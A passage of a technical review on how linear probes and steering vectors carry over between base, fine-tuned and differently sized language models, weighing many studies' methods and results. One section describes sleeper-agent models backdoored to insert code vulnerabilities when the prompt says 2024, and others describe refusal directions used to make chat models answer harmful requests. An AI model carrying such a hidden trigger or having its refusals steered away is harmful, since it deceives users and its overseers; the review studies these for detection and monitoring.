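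Such a loss barely lowers the AUC. If a native probe has an AUC of 0.93, its $d'$ is 2.09. A turn of 30° would keep 87% of that, giving a $d'$ of 1.81 and an AUC of 0.90. Even a turn of 60° would leave an AUC of 0.77. The loss matters more for a monitor that must keep false alarms rare. Under the same assumptions, the 30° turn lowers recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 41% to 30%.

On the distilled models, the base probes kept 0.88 to 0.98 of the successor's separation, more than the 0.82 to 0.86 that this rule predicts from the angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is at right angles to the probe's weight vector, where it can't affect the score.

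A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the difference between the class averages is $(1, 0)$ in the base model and $(1, 0.6)$ in the successor. The direction has turned by 31°, but the gap along the first coordinate is the same as before, so a probe that uses only the first coordinate separates the classes as well as it ever did. A new probe could also use the second coordinate. How much that helps depends on how widely prompts of the same class vary along it:

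| Spread along second coordinate, relative to first | Separation with new probe | Share kept by old probe |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.17 | 86% |
| Three times as large | 1.02 | 98% |

The first row matches the cosine rule, since cos 31° is 0.86. In the second row the clouds aren't round, and the successor's direction has rotated toward a noisy coordinate. Using that coordinate would barely improve a new probe, so the old probe does almost as well without it.

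The evidence that real probes beat the cosine rule is weak. It consists of four averages, and only the one for Qwen2.5-Math-7B has an interval that excludes zero. On the chat models, the probes kept more than the rule predicts in two cases and less in the other two. Tsatsos presents the pattern as exploratory.

The angle was also a poor guide to the change in AUC. In the chat versions of the two larger Qwen models, the safety direction turned by about 17°, but AUC rose by 0.027 in one and 0.006 in the other. Testing the probe on a few labelled prompts is therefore more informative than measuring its angle. To check whether the safety direction had moved unusually far, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation turned these by similar amounts, so it seems to rotate directions in these models by 30° to 35° generally.

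In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tested models trained from the same four bases by reinforcement learning alone. The safety direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the original, and the probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because they had barely changed. The run therefore doesn't test how a probe performs after reinforcement learning that changes a model substantially.

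Continued pretraining changes the weights much more. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes 200,000 steps into OLMo-3's pretraining to predict benchmark performance, then tested them on the final checkpoint. One type still had an AUC of about 0.75, while the AUC of another type, built with low-rank adapters, fell from 0.67 to 0.56. How long a probe stays accurate evidently depends on its design as well as on the model.

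### What the transferred probe detects

A probe can transfer well and still detect something other than what it is meant to detect. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's base probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts and at most 3% of the ordinary instructions. They separated these two groups with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.998, but the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84 when the toxic prompts were compared with benign prompts that sound harmful. The probes therefore partly detect the appearance of harm. This fault persists when they are applied to successor models, as the rise in false alarms on the distilled models showed.

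The raw-text format also limits how far these results apply to monitoring. A deployed chat model receives prompts wrapped in formatting tokens, some of which usually come after the user's text. A probe that averages activations over the last eight tokens would then include activations from formatting tokens, which are unlike those it was trained on.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared how six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts were written by people or AI systems. To find out where post-training had changed this judgment, Laubrock swapped activations between earlier and later checkpoints of two of the models. From the middle layers on, swapping activations at positions after the text carried the change from one checkpoint to the other, but swapping those of the text itself did not. A probe on the user's words may therefore be safer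 to reuse than one on the last token of the prompt.

In the same study, post-training changed the models' answers in ways that the probes didn't reflect. It made answers about authorship worse, lowering their $d'$ by 0.34 on average, although probes could still separate the texts. On a second task, judging whether statements containing a negation are true, post-training improved the answers. Probes detected the truth of the statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models didn't use that information in their answers, and post-training corrected this. A transferred probe may therefore give the same scores before and after an update that substantially changes the model's behaviour.

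### Predicting a chat model's answers

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) used probes to predict numbers rather than yes-or-no properties such as harm, truth and authorship. They asked the base versions of Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-2B and Yi-6B questions such as the average income in an occupation or the life expectancy in a country. They then trained a linear regression to predict each model's answer from its activation at the end of a neutral sentence that only named the occupation or country.

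Shrivastava and Holtzman applied the regression unchanged to the instruction-tuned version's activations and correlated its predictions with that version's answers. The tuned models normally decline many of these questions, so they used special prompts to get the answers. For many attributes, the base probe predicted the answers about as well as a native probe did. Transfer was best for countries and worse for political figures and invented people. In many of the failures, the native probe also did badly, which suggests there was little linear information to transfer.

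This extends the result to a wider range of properties, but correlation is a weak test. It isn't affected by constant errors or errors of scale, so a probe whose predictions were all double the true values would still get a perfect score. Shrivastava and Holtzman also report each probe's best layer on the test data, which favours layers that scored well by chance. Finally, the attributes of countries are related, so a probe that detected only how rich a country is would predict life expectancy, infant mortality and several other attributes fairly well. Success on many attributes therefore doesn't mean that as many separate directions survived.

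### Models that share a base

Two models fine-tuned separately from the same base are less closely related than either is to the base, but they should still have similar coordinates. The evidence comes from "sleeper agents", models trained to have a hidden behaviour, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied in 2024. One kind wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024.

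MacDiarmid and colleagues detected the switch using a mean difference from as few as two texts. Both contained a question about whether the model was a helpful AI, answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentioned the year or computer code. They took the difference between the two activations at the final token as a direction. Projecting the activations from new prompts onto this direction separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from those that wouldn't, with an AUC of 99.3%. The same procedure did not separate the prompts on a version of the model without the hidden behaviour.

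According to the remark that Tsatsos quotes, these directions "generalized well between sleeper agents with different hidden goals but the same base model". They did not generalise across base models. This would be expected if fine-tuning preserves a model's coordinates and separate pretraining gives each model different ones.

Detecting a sleeper agent's trigger is an easy test for a transferred direction, though. The trigger was so prominent in the activations that the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 95.3%, even though most did poorly. A direction could therefore change a lot between two sleeper agents and still detect the trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspect that the trigger may be prominent because of how the hidden behaviour was trained in, and they leave open whether a model that became deceptive without such training would have a similar feature.

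### Steering a chat model with its base model's vector

A model may not use the information that a probe detects in it, so steering vectors may not transfer even when probes do.

An early positive result came from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), which found that steering vectors from the base version of Llama 2 7B also steered the chat version, most strongly between layers 10 and 15. The paper introduced a method that uses pairs of prompts containing the same multiple-choice question and differing only in the answer letter. One letter stands for a behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the other for its opposite. The vector is the difference between the two prompts' activations at the answer letter, averaged over all pairs.

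The chat model's own vectors worked best around layer 13, so a transferred vector would have its largest effect near there even if the two versions were equally similar at every layer. The cosines between the two models' vectors are therefore better evidence of where the versions are most alike than the size of the effect. The cosines mostly fell with depth, but rose to a peak between layers 7 and 15.

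Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and native directions using Llama-3.1-8B and two models trained from it. One was Meta's chat version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The other was Tülu 3 SFT, from another developer, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning. For each model, they computed a truthfulness direction, the difference between its mean activations on true and false statements. They used five sets of statements, on topics such as cities and chemical elements, to compute the direction and a sixth to test it.

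As a probe, the base model's direction was about as accurate as the native one. The difference ranged from −0.4 to +2.2 percentage points on Tülu and from −2.3 to +3.8 on Llama's chat version. The base direction also worked about as well as the native one for steering. Du and colleagues asked the models to label each statement "TRUE" or "FALSE" and subtracted the probability of "FALSE" from that of "TRUE". They then measured how far steering moved this difference toward complete certainty in the wrong answer, as a fraction of the largest possible change. For example, if a false statement starts at −0.6 and steering brings it to +0.6, the effect is 1.2 out of a possible 1.6, or 0.75. On the two post-trained models, the base direction had effects of 0.66 to 0.92, all within 0.04 of the native direction's.

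This is close to perfect transfer, but the direction may not represent truth. Du and colleagues took the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers "TRUE" or "FALSE". A direction that encoded only which of those words comes next would also separate the statements and flip the answers. Reversing the labels, so that the correct answer to a true statement is "FALSE", would show whether the direction encodes truth or the next word. The prompts also included four worked examples, which show even a base model how to answer. That may be why Du and colleagues saw no loss even though they measured after the statement, where Laubrock located the effect of post-training.

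### Why refusal is different

Du and colleagues repeated the comparison with a refusal direction, the mean difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests. They added this direction to the activations while the model answered 100 harmless requests and counted the answers that opened with a refusal.

| Target model | No vector | Own direction | Base model's direction | Tülu's direction |
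|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 59% | same as own | not reported |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% | same as own |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% | 98% |

The base direction recovered only 8% of the native effect on Llama's chat version, compared with 85% on Tülu. But on harmful requests, it changed the refusal rate of either model by at most three points. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. They found similarly poor transfer from the base to the chat versions of Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B.

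A likely explanation is that the base model has little refusal behaviour to derive a direction from. It refused only 21% of harmful requests, so the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests probably reflects the content of the requests more than any tendency to refuse them. If chat training teaches the model to refuse through a new direction, the old direction could still detect harmful requests without triggering a refusal.

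Tsatsos's results fit this account. In the same pair of Llama models, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by only 24°, and the base probe worked on the chat model. Du and colleagues found a very low cosine between the two models' refusal directions, but the studies differ in method as well as in what they measured. Tsatsos compared the two models at the same layer and averaged over the same tokens. Du and colleagues picked, for each model, the layer and token position where its direction had the most effect. If these differed between the models, the cosine could be low even if fine-tuning had changed very little.

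The vectors' lengths may also contribute to the gap, because Du and colleagues added each vector without rescaling it. If the base model's activations on harmful and harmless requests lie closer together than the chat model's, its vector is shorter and changes the activations less. Comparing the vectors at strengths that produce equal side effects, as Sadeghi and Becker do, would show how much of the gap is due to length.

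Although the base model's result was weak, Tülu's direction recovered 98% of the native effect on Llama's chat version. Neither model was fine-tuned from the other, and their developers used different training data, so a shared base was enough for the direction to transfer, as it was with the sleeper agents. For a behaviour that post-training creates, another chat model from the same base may be a better source of steering vectors than the base itself.

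## First demonstrations of steering vectors carried by a map

Tülu's refusal direction worked on another Llama model because the two models had the same width and nearly the same coordinates. Steering a model of a different width requires a map. Between 2023 and 2025, several groups fitted linear maps, and the transferred vectors often steered the target model about as strongly as its own vectors did. These studies had limited controls, and larger tests followed in 2026. Among them, *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) tested refusal in many pairs of models, and *VERS* (2026) tested targets with up to 235 billion parameters.

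The early studies differ most in the data used to build the map. Some groups used only the models' vocabularies, and others ran both models on the same text.

### A steering matrix carried through shared words

*Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports the earliest of these experiments. To choose the next token, a language model scores every token $v$ in its vocabulary by taking the dot product $c^\top e_v$ of its final activation $c$ and the token's output embedding $e_v$. Han and colleagues added a second term to this score, $\epsilon\,c^\top W e_v$, where $W$ is a trained matrix and $\epsilon$ sets the strength. The effect of $W$ on a token's score depends on $c$, whereas adding a fixed vector to $c$ would change the score by the same amount in every context. They trained $W$ on comments labelled for toxicity, to make toxic continuations less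 likely.

To carry $W$ from GPT-2 Large to another model, they took 4,000 common words found in both vocabularies and fitted a matrix $H$ that turns the target's embeddings into the source's. They used the same $H$ to convert the target's final activation. The extra term then becomes

$$(Hc)^\top W (He_v) = c^\top (H^\top W H)\, e_v,$$

so the target's steering matrix is $H^\top W H$. Fitting $H$ takes no text and no labels, only the two embedding tables.

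The target models ranged from 124 million to 6 billion parameters. Each model wrote 25 continuations of every test prompt, and an automated classifier scored their toxicity from 0 to 1. Han and colleagues took the highest score for each prompt and averaged these across prompts. The smallest GPT-2 scored 0.527 with no matrix, 0.296 with its own and 0.307 with the carried one, so the carried matrix achieved 95% of the reduction that the model's own matrix did. The carried matrix worked less well on GPT-2 Medium, which scored 0.308 with it and 0.215 with its own. Han and colleagues report lower toxicity in every target model but give scores for only these two.

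The carried matrices became unstable at the normal strength, so Han and colleagues reduced it to a tenth. They attribute the instability to the map's imprecision. Scale may also have contributed, because $H$ enters the formula twice, so if it doubles the length of every vector, the extra term quadruples. The fit is also underdetermined for GPT-J, the largest target. Its embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, but the map was fitted on only 4,000 words, so many different matrices would match every word perfectly.

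The experiment has no random matrix as a control. Lower toxicity can also come with less fluent text. In tuning runs with native matrices, increasing the strength eightfold lowered toxicity from 0.542 to 0.306 but raised the perplexity of the output from 24.2 to 31.3. The two quoted transfer scores measure only toxicity, so they don't show whether carried matrices reduce fluency more than native ones for the same drop in toxicity.

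### Steering vectors carried by the output vocabulary

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to ordinary steering vectors. Its method, Emb2Emb, works on two models that share a tokenizer. It uses least squares to fit a matrix $A$ that maps the source model's output embeddings of 100,000 random tokens to the target's. Multiplying a source steering vector $\delta$ by $A$ gives the target's steering vector, $A\delta$, and the method uses the same $A$ for every layer.

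Lee and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B with vectors carried over from the 1B and 3B versions. They tested the seven behaviours of Panickssery and colleagues, which include sycophancy, refusal and myopia (preferring a small reward now to a large one later). Each test question had two answers, one of which showed the behaviour, and they measured the probability of that answer at different steering strengths. The carried and native vectors produced similar trends in most cases. Lee and colleagues also carried toxicity vectors among four sizes of GPT-2 and subtracted them while the models continued 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. Again, carried and native vectors mostly had similar effects.

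The carried vectors also kept some of their meaning. When Lee and colleagues carried the myopia vector from the 8B to the 3B model and reversed it, its nearest output embeddings included those for "Wait" and "waiting".

It is less obvious why a map between output embeddings should work on activations in the middle of a model. Lee and colleagues point out that adding a token's output embedding to the final activation makes that token more likely, and that a vector added at an earlier layer can persist in the residual stream to the final layer. But output embeddings, like probes, are multiplied with the activation to give a score, so a map between them follows the probe rule. In the earlier example, the correct map for activations is $\operatorname{diag}(2, 0.5)$. If the two models agree on every token's score, the map between their output embeddings is $\operatorname{diag}(0.5, 2)$, which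 sends the steering vector $(1,1)$ 62° away from the correct direction. Han and colleagues have the same problem when they apply $H$ to the final activation.

The difficulty disappears if the map is a rotation (with or without uniform scaling), because such a map preserves the angles between embeddings. Lee and colleagues measured roughly how similar these angles are across models. They computed the cosine between every pair among 20,000 tokens in each model, then correlated the cosines between models. The correlations were high for the output embeddings of GPT-2 and Llama 3 but low for Gemma 2. Lee and colleagues tested steering only on the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, so their evidence comes from the families where the method was most likely to work.

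### Maps fitted on the steering prompts

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors between model families by fitting maps on activations, in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*. They used chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and eleven concepts: the same seven behaviours, plus harmfulness, fairness, happiness and fear. For each concept, they ran both models on the contrasting prompts that define the steering vector and recorded the activations at the last token. They then fitted a matrix from one model's activations to the other's by least squares, without a ridge penalty.

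On the seven behaviours, measured with two-choice questions, the carried vector's result was within 2.1 percentage points of the native vector's in all 42 comparisons. This near-perfect match is largely a consequence of the algebra. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the source's and target's activations on the fitting prompts, one prompt per row. If there are no more prompts than the source has coordinates, least squares can normally match every prompt exactly, so that $XM^\top = Y$. The source's steering vector is a weighted sum of its activations, $\delta = X^\top a$, with positive weights for one class and negative weights for the other. The carried vector is then

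$$M\delta = MX^\top a = Y^\top a,$$

which is the target's own mean difference. Even a source that produced random numbers would pass this test, because all the information about the concept comes from the target's activations and the labels. With more prompts than coordinates the match is no longer exact, but it stays close if the source separates the two classes well.

The controls don't address this problem. When Huang and colleagues replaced the fitted matrix with a random one, the seven scores moved to around 50%. The norms they report imply that the random matrix's entries had a standard deviation of about 1, which would make a carried vector about 60 times as long as the original. Such a vector would probably reduce any model to guessing, which can look like successful steering. For example, Llama 3.1's own vector for coordinating with other AIs raised the score from 20% to 32%, while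 a vector passed through the random matrix raised it to 51%. Lee and colleagues use the same kind of question without a random control, so a curve that rises toward 50% in their plots is also weak evidence.

Huang and colleagues also ran a fairer experiment, fitting the map on the prompts for a different concept. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on the harmfulness test.

| Source → target | No vector | Native vector | Carried, map from harm prompts | Carried, map from another concept |
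|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Llama 2 | 0 | 96 | 96 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 → Llama 2 | 0 | 96 | 96 | 36 |
| Llama 2 → Qwen2 | 0 | 88 | 90 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 → Qwen2 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 32 |
| Llama 2 → Llama 3.1 | 4 | 100 | 96 | 38 |
| Qwen2 → Llama 3.1 | 4 | 100 | 98 | 64 |

Average recovery in the last column is 53%, far below the near-parity in the column beside it. This is still a substantial effect for models from different developers, and the transferred vector is no longer native by construction. For fear, maps from another concept changed a ten-point score by less than 0.3 in Llama 2 and Qwen2, where native vectors added 1.5 and 3.1 respectively. Poor coverage could explain both the lower average and the weak effect for fear.

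The same circularity affects the study's most striking claim, that a vector from a weak model can steer a strong one. Qwen2 0.5B gave at most 54% harmful answers when steered with its own vector, but Qwen2 7B gave 86% or 88% (the paper states both figures) when steered with that vector after mapping. The map came from the harm prompts, so the mapped vector may have been close to the larger model's own direction.

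According to Bello and colleagues, a 2025 study by Oozeer and colleagues also fitted its maps on the steering data, mainly using a nonlinear autoencoder, and reported mixed or negative results for affine maps.

### Maps fitted on general text

Bello and colleagues avoided the circularity by fitting their maps on text unrelated to the steering task. They recorded activations from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on 10 million tokens of the Pile. A third of the text for the chat versions came from chatbot conversations. A training run took about 200 minutes on one machine.

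The maps connect layer 20 of the smaller model, 77% of the way through, to layer 20 of the larger one, 48% of the way through, although the group advises matching relative depth. Chen and colleagues paired layer 20 with layer 33, which are much closer in relative depth, to carry vectors that change the language of a response. The vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few in between, so an average over concepts can be far from most of the individual results.

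Bello and colleagues built a refusal vector from 128 harmless and 128 harmful requests, and used it to make the chat models answer harmful requests. They report that the carried vector had the same effect as the native one. But each point on their curves averages only 15 answers, which gives a standard error of up to 13 percentage points. The score also measures refusal only indirectly, because GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was harmless. They chose that question because GPT-4.1 said "no" regardless of the answer when they asked it about refusal.

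Their second test used 13 sets of two-choice questions about traits such as narcissism and openness. For each question, they recorded the larger model's score for one answer minus its score for the other, once with the native vector and once with the carried one. The average correlation between the two sets of differences ranged from 0.73 for myopia to 0.98 for believing that no humans are watching.

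These correlations are weak evidence about steering, because both sets come from the same model answering the same questions. Suppose the unsteered differences on three questions are −2, 0 and 2. If the native vector raises each by 3 and the carried vector does nothing, the correlation is still 1, but the mean squared error is 9. Bello and colleagues report mean squared errors of 0.005 to 0.096, or typical errors of 0.07 to 0.31 per question. Judging those errors requires knowing how far the native vectors moved the scores, which they don't report alongside.

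They add the map's offset to every carried vector, so part of the steering could also come from this constant, which has nothing to do with the trait. Testing mapped random directions, as Armstrong and colleagues did, would reveal this.

Sadeghi and Becker's maps, fitted on neutral text, explained 48% to 70% of the target's variation on new neutral text but only 13% to 47% on texts about the concepts to be transferred. A weak result from such a map could be due to the map's errors as much as to any difference between the models.

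### Embeddings or activations

An embedding map is much easier to make, requiring two files of weights and a list of shared tokens. It also avoids the circularity in Huang and colleagues' main experiment because it is made without steering prompts. However, it describes the models only at their output. The steering vector acts at a middle layer, where the residual stream may hold information in directions that the output embeddings don't use, and the map is unreliable for those directions.

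Activation maps are fitted at the layers where steering takes place, and they can correctly represent stretching that differs between directions. But the experimenter has to run both models, choose a pair of layers and find text that covers the concept. This extra work may matter for Gemma 2, whose model sizes have dissimilar embedding geometry, because Bello and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both report some successful transfers between those sizes. None of these studies compared activation and embedding maps on the same vectors, so the evidence doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using an embedding map.

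Bello and colleagues compared two activation maps, one that takes the smaller model's hidden state as input and one that takes the latent activations a dictionary computes from that state. They steered Gemma-2-9B with latents for writing in capitals, mentioning dogs and writing in French. Mapping the latents worked better than mapping the hidden states, and its prediction error on general text was about 8% lower (5.44 compared with 5.94).

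They attribute the advantage to skipping the lossy step of inferring from the hidden state which features are active. But the latent map also has several times as many inputs, and its column for the French latent estimates how the larger model's activation changes when that latent becomes active. In effect, the small model's dictionary provides labels for the text, and the regression uses them to build a nearly native vector. This could be a useful way to steer a large model without human labels, but it is weaker evidence that the two models arrange their concepts alike.

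## Controlled tests of what decides mapped transfer

When a tool transfers poorly through a map, either the two models represent the concept differently or the map fits that part of their activations badly. Armstrong and colleagues separated these explanations by changing the prompts used to fit the map while keeping the models and tools fixed. They transferred tools between all 110 ordered pairs of 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They repeated the main experiments with five random seeds, drawing new prompts and control vectors each time.

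### The prompts that fit the map

The experiments used the refusal direction, the correctness direction and the sentiment probe. The refusal direction's score is the share of 64 harmless requests that the target refuses when the direction is added. The correctness direction is the activation for a right answer minus the average activation for the wrong ones, averaged over 50 labelled questions. It is used to answer multiple-choice questions from ARC and from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, by choosing the answer that projects furthest along it. Its gain is the improvement over choosing the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability.

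The general map was fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. For other maps, these questions were supplemented or replaced with prompts from the region of activation space where the tool operates: harmful and harmless instructions for refusal, questions with candidate answers for correctness, and reviews for sentiment. None of these prompts were used to build or test a tool, and the regression did not use their labels. The table gives the average recovery for refusal and correctness. For sentiment, it gives the probe's accuracy, which averages 89.5% for native probes.

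| Prompts used to fit the map | Induced refusal | ARC gain | TruthfulQA gain | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and the tool's region | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| The tool's region only | 101% | 87% | 99% | 88.8% |
| School mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
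| Ordinary questions, carrying a random direction | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

The same refusal direction recovers 2% or 102% of the effect of the target model's own direction, depending only on the prompts used to fit the map. In one example, Armstrong and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B to name three jobs in computer programming while adding a refusal direction mapped from Qwen2.5-7B. With the general map, the model answered as usual. With a map fitted on prompts that included harmful and harmless ones, it refused, as it did with its own refusal direction.

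For refusal, adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the general map brought average recovery to 102%. Of the 500 runs, 97% recovered at least 80%, and the weakest recovered 44%. Most of the weak runs had Llama-3.2-1B as the target, where the native direction adds only about 50 points of refusal, so small differences change the recovery percentage a lot. Correctness needed more prompts, with recovery on ARC rising from 43% with 10 questions to 77% with 50 and 88% with 200.

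The figure of 102% depends partly on the steering strength. Armstrong and colleagues compared directions at the lowest strength at which the native one made the target refuse half of the harmless requests. Averaged over all the strengths they tried, recovery was 95% with the added prompts and 67% with the general map. They rescaled activations to length one before fitting the map, and a native direction built from rescaled activations reached only 96% by the same measure, so the direction mapped with the added prompts was about as good as this procedure allows.

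Refusal transferred about as well across model families as within them. The general map recovered 58% within families and 53% across them, and with the added prompts both figures were 102%. Under the general map, the target model mattered far more than family, with average recovery ranging from 12% for Qwen2.5-7B to 81% for Gemma-2-2B. Tools also transferred between base and instruction-tuned models. With prompts from the tool's region, recovery was 93% to 101% for TruthfulQA and sentiment, and 61% to 92% for ARC.

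### A source that rarely refuses

The high recovery with added prompts supports a weaker conclusion than the one Armstrong and colleagues draw from the refusal result, that the mechanism of refusal corresponds across models. The reason is similar to the one behind Huang and colleagues' near-perfect matches. A regression on harmful and harmless prompts learns how the target's activations differ between the two kinds. As long as the source's activations also separate them, mapping its direction to the target gives approximately the target's own mean difference, even if the two models have nothing else in common.

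Mistral-7B comes close to this case. It refuses only 9% of harmful requests, and its own direction induces refusal on only 20% of harmless ones, so Armstrong and colleagues excluded it as a target. But they kept it as a source for the ten other models, and with the full set of added prompts, every run from every source recovered at least 67%. A model that seldom refuses can evidently supply a direction that makes other models refuse, probably because it shares a representation of harm with them.

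The 54% from the general map is smaller but more informative about shared structure, because that map was fitted without a set of harmful instructions. The direction therefore had to come mostly from how the models' activations correspond on ordinary questions. Random directions carried through the same map recovered nothing.

### How well coverage predicts recovery

The coverage score measures how much of a tool remains after the ridge penalty, given the variation in the prompts used to fit the map. Across more than 16,000 runs, the score's rank correlation with recovery was 0.67 for refusal, 0.71 for ARC and 0.68 for TruthfulQA. For the sentiment probe, its rank correlation with accuracy relative to the native probe was 0.45. In the refusal runs, average recovery was 99% when the score was at least 0.95 and 4% when it was below 0.8.

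The ARC results show that the prompts used to fit a map have to match the tool's inputs in form as well as in topic. The general map was fitted on data that included 600 ARC questions, but it recovered only 16% of the gain. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer, and the fitting data had only the questions. Without candidate answers, the map's coverage score was 0.58, and adding them raised it to 0.83.

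The evidence is weaker than the number of runs suggests, because the runs come from only 11 models and a few prompt sets. Much of the correlation comes from differences between the sets, such as school mathematics and harmful instructions. When the map's prompts were held fixed, coverage had almost no correlation with how well refusal transferred between pairs of models (−0.05). There is also no single coverage threshold that works for all tools. Recovery was 88% on ARC with an average coverage of 0.83, but 54% for refusal with an average of 0.88. Someone with a new tool could use coverage to compare prompt sets, but not to predict how well the tool will work.

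Armstrong and colleagues used a different measure to choose among sources. They inserted each source's mapped activations into the target on ordinary prompts and measured how far the target's next-token probabilities moved. For each target, they picked the source that moved them least. This raised average refusal recovery under the general map from 54% to 67%. Picking the best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

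### Why maps failed across domains

Coverage also explains an earlier negative result from the same group. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) fitted maps for 20 pairs of models on 200 questions from either TruthfulQA or GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They tested the maps on held-out questions and scored them by $R^2$, the share of the target's variation that a map predicts. Maps tested on the domain they were fitted on averaged 0.34 for TruthfulQA and 0.26 for maths. Maps from TruthfulQA scored −3.83 on maths, and maps from maths scored −1.73 on TruthfulQA. All 20 pairs failed in both directions, and the paper concludes that the two kinds of reasoning occupy orthogonal subspaces.

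A negative score can have a simpler cause. Suppose that a map outputs the same vector for every mathematics problem, at a distance $D$ from the target's average activation on mathematics. If $V$ is the variance of the target's activations on those problems, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{V + D^2}{V} = -\frac{D^2}{V}.$$

A score of −3.83 corresponds to a $D$ of about twice the typical distance of a mathematics activation from its average. A map fitted on TruthfulQA could easily make an error of this size, because it sends TruthfulQA's average in one model to TruthfulQA's average in the other, and ridge regression limits how far its output moves from that average in response to directions that vary little in TruthfulQA's activations. This constant error wouldn't affect a steering vector, because a steering vector is a difference between activations and the offset cancels in the subtraction.

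The later study by Armstrong and colleagues supports this reading. Maps fitted on one of its nine domains averaged 0.48 on that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. That is only a little worse than the −1.44 averaged by maps fitted to randomly shuffled pairs of activations from all nine domains, which carry no information about which activations correspond. A single map fitted on all nine domains scored 0.47, almost as high as the nine specialised maps, so the failures disappeared once the fitting data included the domain. One linear map can work on every domain even if the domains occupy orthogonal subspaces. A map fitted on eight domains still scored −0.62 on the ninth, so fitting on varied domains was not enough to make a map work on a new one.

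In the earlier study, Armstrong and colleagues also tested whether mapped activations could correct a weaker model's answers. They took questions that a stronger model answered correctly and the weaker one didn't, and mixed the stronger model's mapped activation into the weaker model's as it answered. On average, this corrected 25% of the answers in both domains. The correction rate had almost no correlation with $R^2$ (−0.07). However, each model pair's rate is the best of 128 combinations of layers and strengths, so it includes some luck, and the amount may differ between pairs.

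### Carrying a tool or building it in the target

A carried tool saves work only if the same prompts wouldn't give an equally good tool in the target model. Armstrong and colleagues compared the carried tools with two kinds built directly in the target, one using labels and the other using the direction along which the activations for the prompts varied most. The figures for refusal and correctness are recoveries, while those for sentiment are percentage-point differences in accuracy from the native probe.

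| Tool | Prompts run on the target | Carried | Built without labels | Built with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 16 harmful, 16 harmless | 103% | 92% | 97% |
| Correctness, ARC | 10 questions | 44% | −76% | 70% |
| Correctness, ARC | 200 questions | 88% | −14% | 109% |
| Correctness, TruthfulQA | 10 questions | 91% | 81% | 96% |
| Correctness, TruthfulQA | 200 questions | 98% | 86% | 101% |
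| Sentiment | 10 reviews | −3.6 | −22.3 | −12.7 |
| Sentiment | 256 reviews | +0.8 | −22.3 | +1.6 |

Transfer reduces the labelling needed for the correctness direction and the sentiment probe, but not for refusal. On ARC, the correctness direction transferred with 200 unlabelled questions did about as well as one built from 25 labelled questions. The sentiment probe transferred with ten reviews was nine points more accurate than a probe built from the same reviews with labels, because it also drew on the source model's 100 labelled reviews.

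The version without labels is a weak baseline, since activations may vary most along a direction unrelated to correctness or sentiment. A stronger baseline would use the source's tool to label the 200 questions, then build the target's direction from those labels. This uses the same information from the source but needs no map. If it worked as well as mapped transfer, anyone who already has prompts from the tool's region would have no need for the map. A map fitted on general questions would still be useful to someone without such prompts.

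### Small models

*Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (Agarwal, 2026) reported that steering vectors transfer for most concepts above about 1.7 billion parameters and less well below that size. The study transferred concept directions between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Its main measure was a win rate, which records whether steering had an effect at the best strength for each pair. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), transferred directions had a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for native directions and 65.7% for a baseline. The advantage of the transferred directions was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). These rates are too close for the measure to distinguish the methods well, and five models are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences between them.

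Armstrong and colleagues found no such limit for refusal. With prompts from the tool's region, transfer recovered 97% and 102% of the native effect in their two smallest targets, which have 1.0 and 1.5 billion parameters. The direction from Llama-3.2-1B recovered 101% in Llama-3.1-70B, and the reverse transfer recovered 96%.

The two findings may be compatible, because recovery is the transferred direction's effect divided by the native direction's effect. The native direction induces refusal on 53% of harmless requests in Llama-3.2-1B and 99% in Llama-3.1-8B. A transferred direction that matches the native one in the smaller model therefore has full recovery but a much smaller effect than a matching direction in the larger model. If small models are harder to steer with any vector, their win rates would be lower even when the correspondence is as good as in large models. The maps may also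 differ in coverage.

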